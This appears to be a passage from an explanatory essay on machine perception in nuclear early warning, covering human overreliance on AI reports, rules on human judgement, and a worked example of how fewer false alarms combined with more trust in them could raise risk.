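Experiments suggest that having the machine explain its report may not solve the problem. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested explanations on tasks such as judging whether a review was positive. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, and providing explanations made no significant difference.

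Few of these tasks resemble missile warning, where explanations would probably help even less. A person can check an explanation of a review against the words on the page, but an officer told that a system reported a missile because of a faint infrared pattern has no separate way to check that claim.

Information about when the system fails might be more useful. A notice that the sun was in line with the missile fields would have given Petrov a specific reason for doubt, and he could have checked the alignment with an astronomical table. But engineers can provide such notices only for failures they already know about.

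### Rules on human judgement

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such rules are worth having, but human control does not always prevent mistakes. In 2003, Patriot crews made the final decision to fire on the friendly aircraft they shot down.

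The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 went somewhat further. It promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. That could cover early warning, but a person who merely passes on a model's report would also count as in the loop. A stricter rule would require evidence that does not come from the same model.

Russia's published doctrine puts more weight on the warning itself. Since 2020 it has allowed Russia to use nuclear weapons after receiving "reliable data" on a ballistic missile attack, and a 2024 revision extended this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks this may be meant to make attackers uncertain and does not prove that Russia prefers to launch on warning. The doctrine does not define what makes data reliable.

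Governments may also see an advantage in less human control. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, gave British members of Parliament and members of the public a fictional crisis in which Russia threatens to use nuclear weapons. They found some evidence, though inconsistent, that threats were more credible or effective if an automated system would carry them out. The public thought automation made accidental use more likely, but the politicians did not.

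### Fewer false alarms or less checking

Some researchers expect better machine perception to make nuclear decisions safer, because earlier and more accurate warnings would give leaders more time to think. Horowitz and colleagues agree that it could, but warn that people may defer to the machine instead of using their own judgement. In 2019 they considered machine learning too immature to handle nuclear tasks without human control. Hawley's experience with Patriot supports the more pessimistic view that people will approve reports they cannot assess.

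Both predictions could come true. Suppose a warning system produces ten false alarms in a decade, and leaders have a one in 1,000 chance of acting on each. The risk over the decade is about 1 per cent. If AI cuts the number of false alarms to one, but the system's good record raises the chance that leaders act on an alarm to one in 50, the risk doubles to 2 per cent. In this example, AI reduces the risk only if the chance of leaders acting on each alarm rises less than tenfold. Nobody has measured how much it would rise among nuclear leaders, and the few real alarms differ too much to provide an estimate.

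Patriot operators now train on scenarios like those of 2003. Armed forces could measure how often their own crews accept false alarms by inserting realistic ones into exercises. The results would probably understate the real rate, because a crew that expects some false alarms in an exercise may be more careful than it would be in a real crisis.

A government can also reduce its dependence on warnings by preparing to retaliate after an attack. Podvig cites a Soviet document in which the military assumed that only about 15 per cent of its mobile launchers would survive, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Leaders who believe their surviving weapons could do this can wait to see whether an alarm is real.
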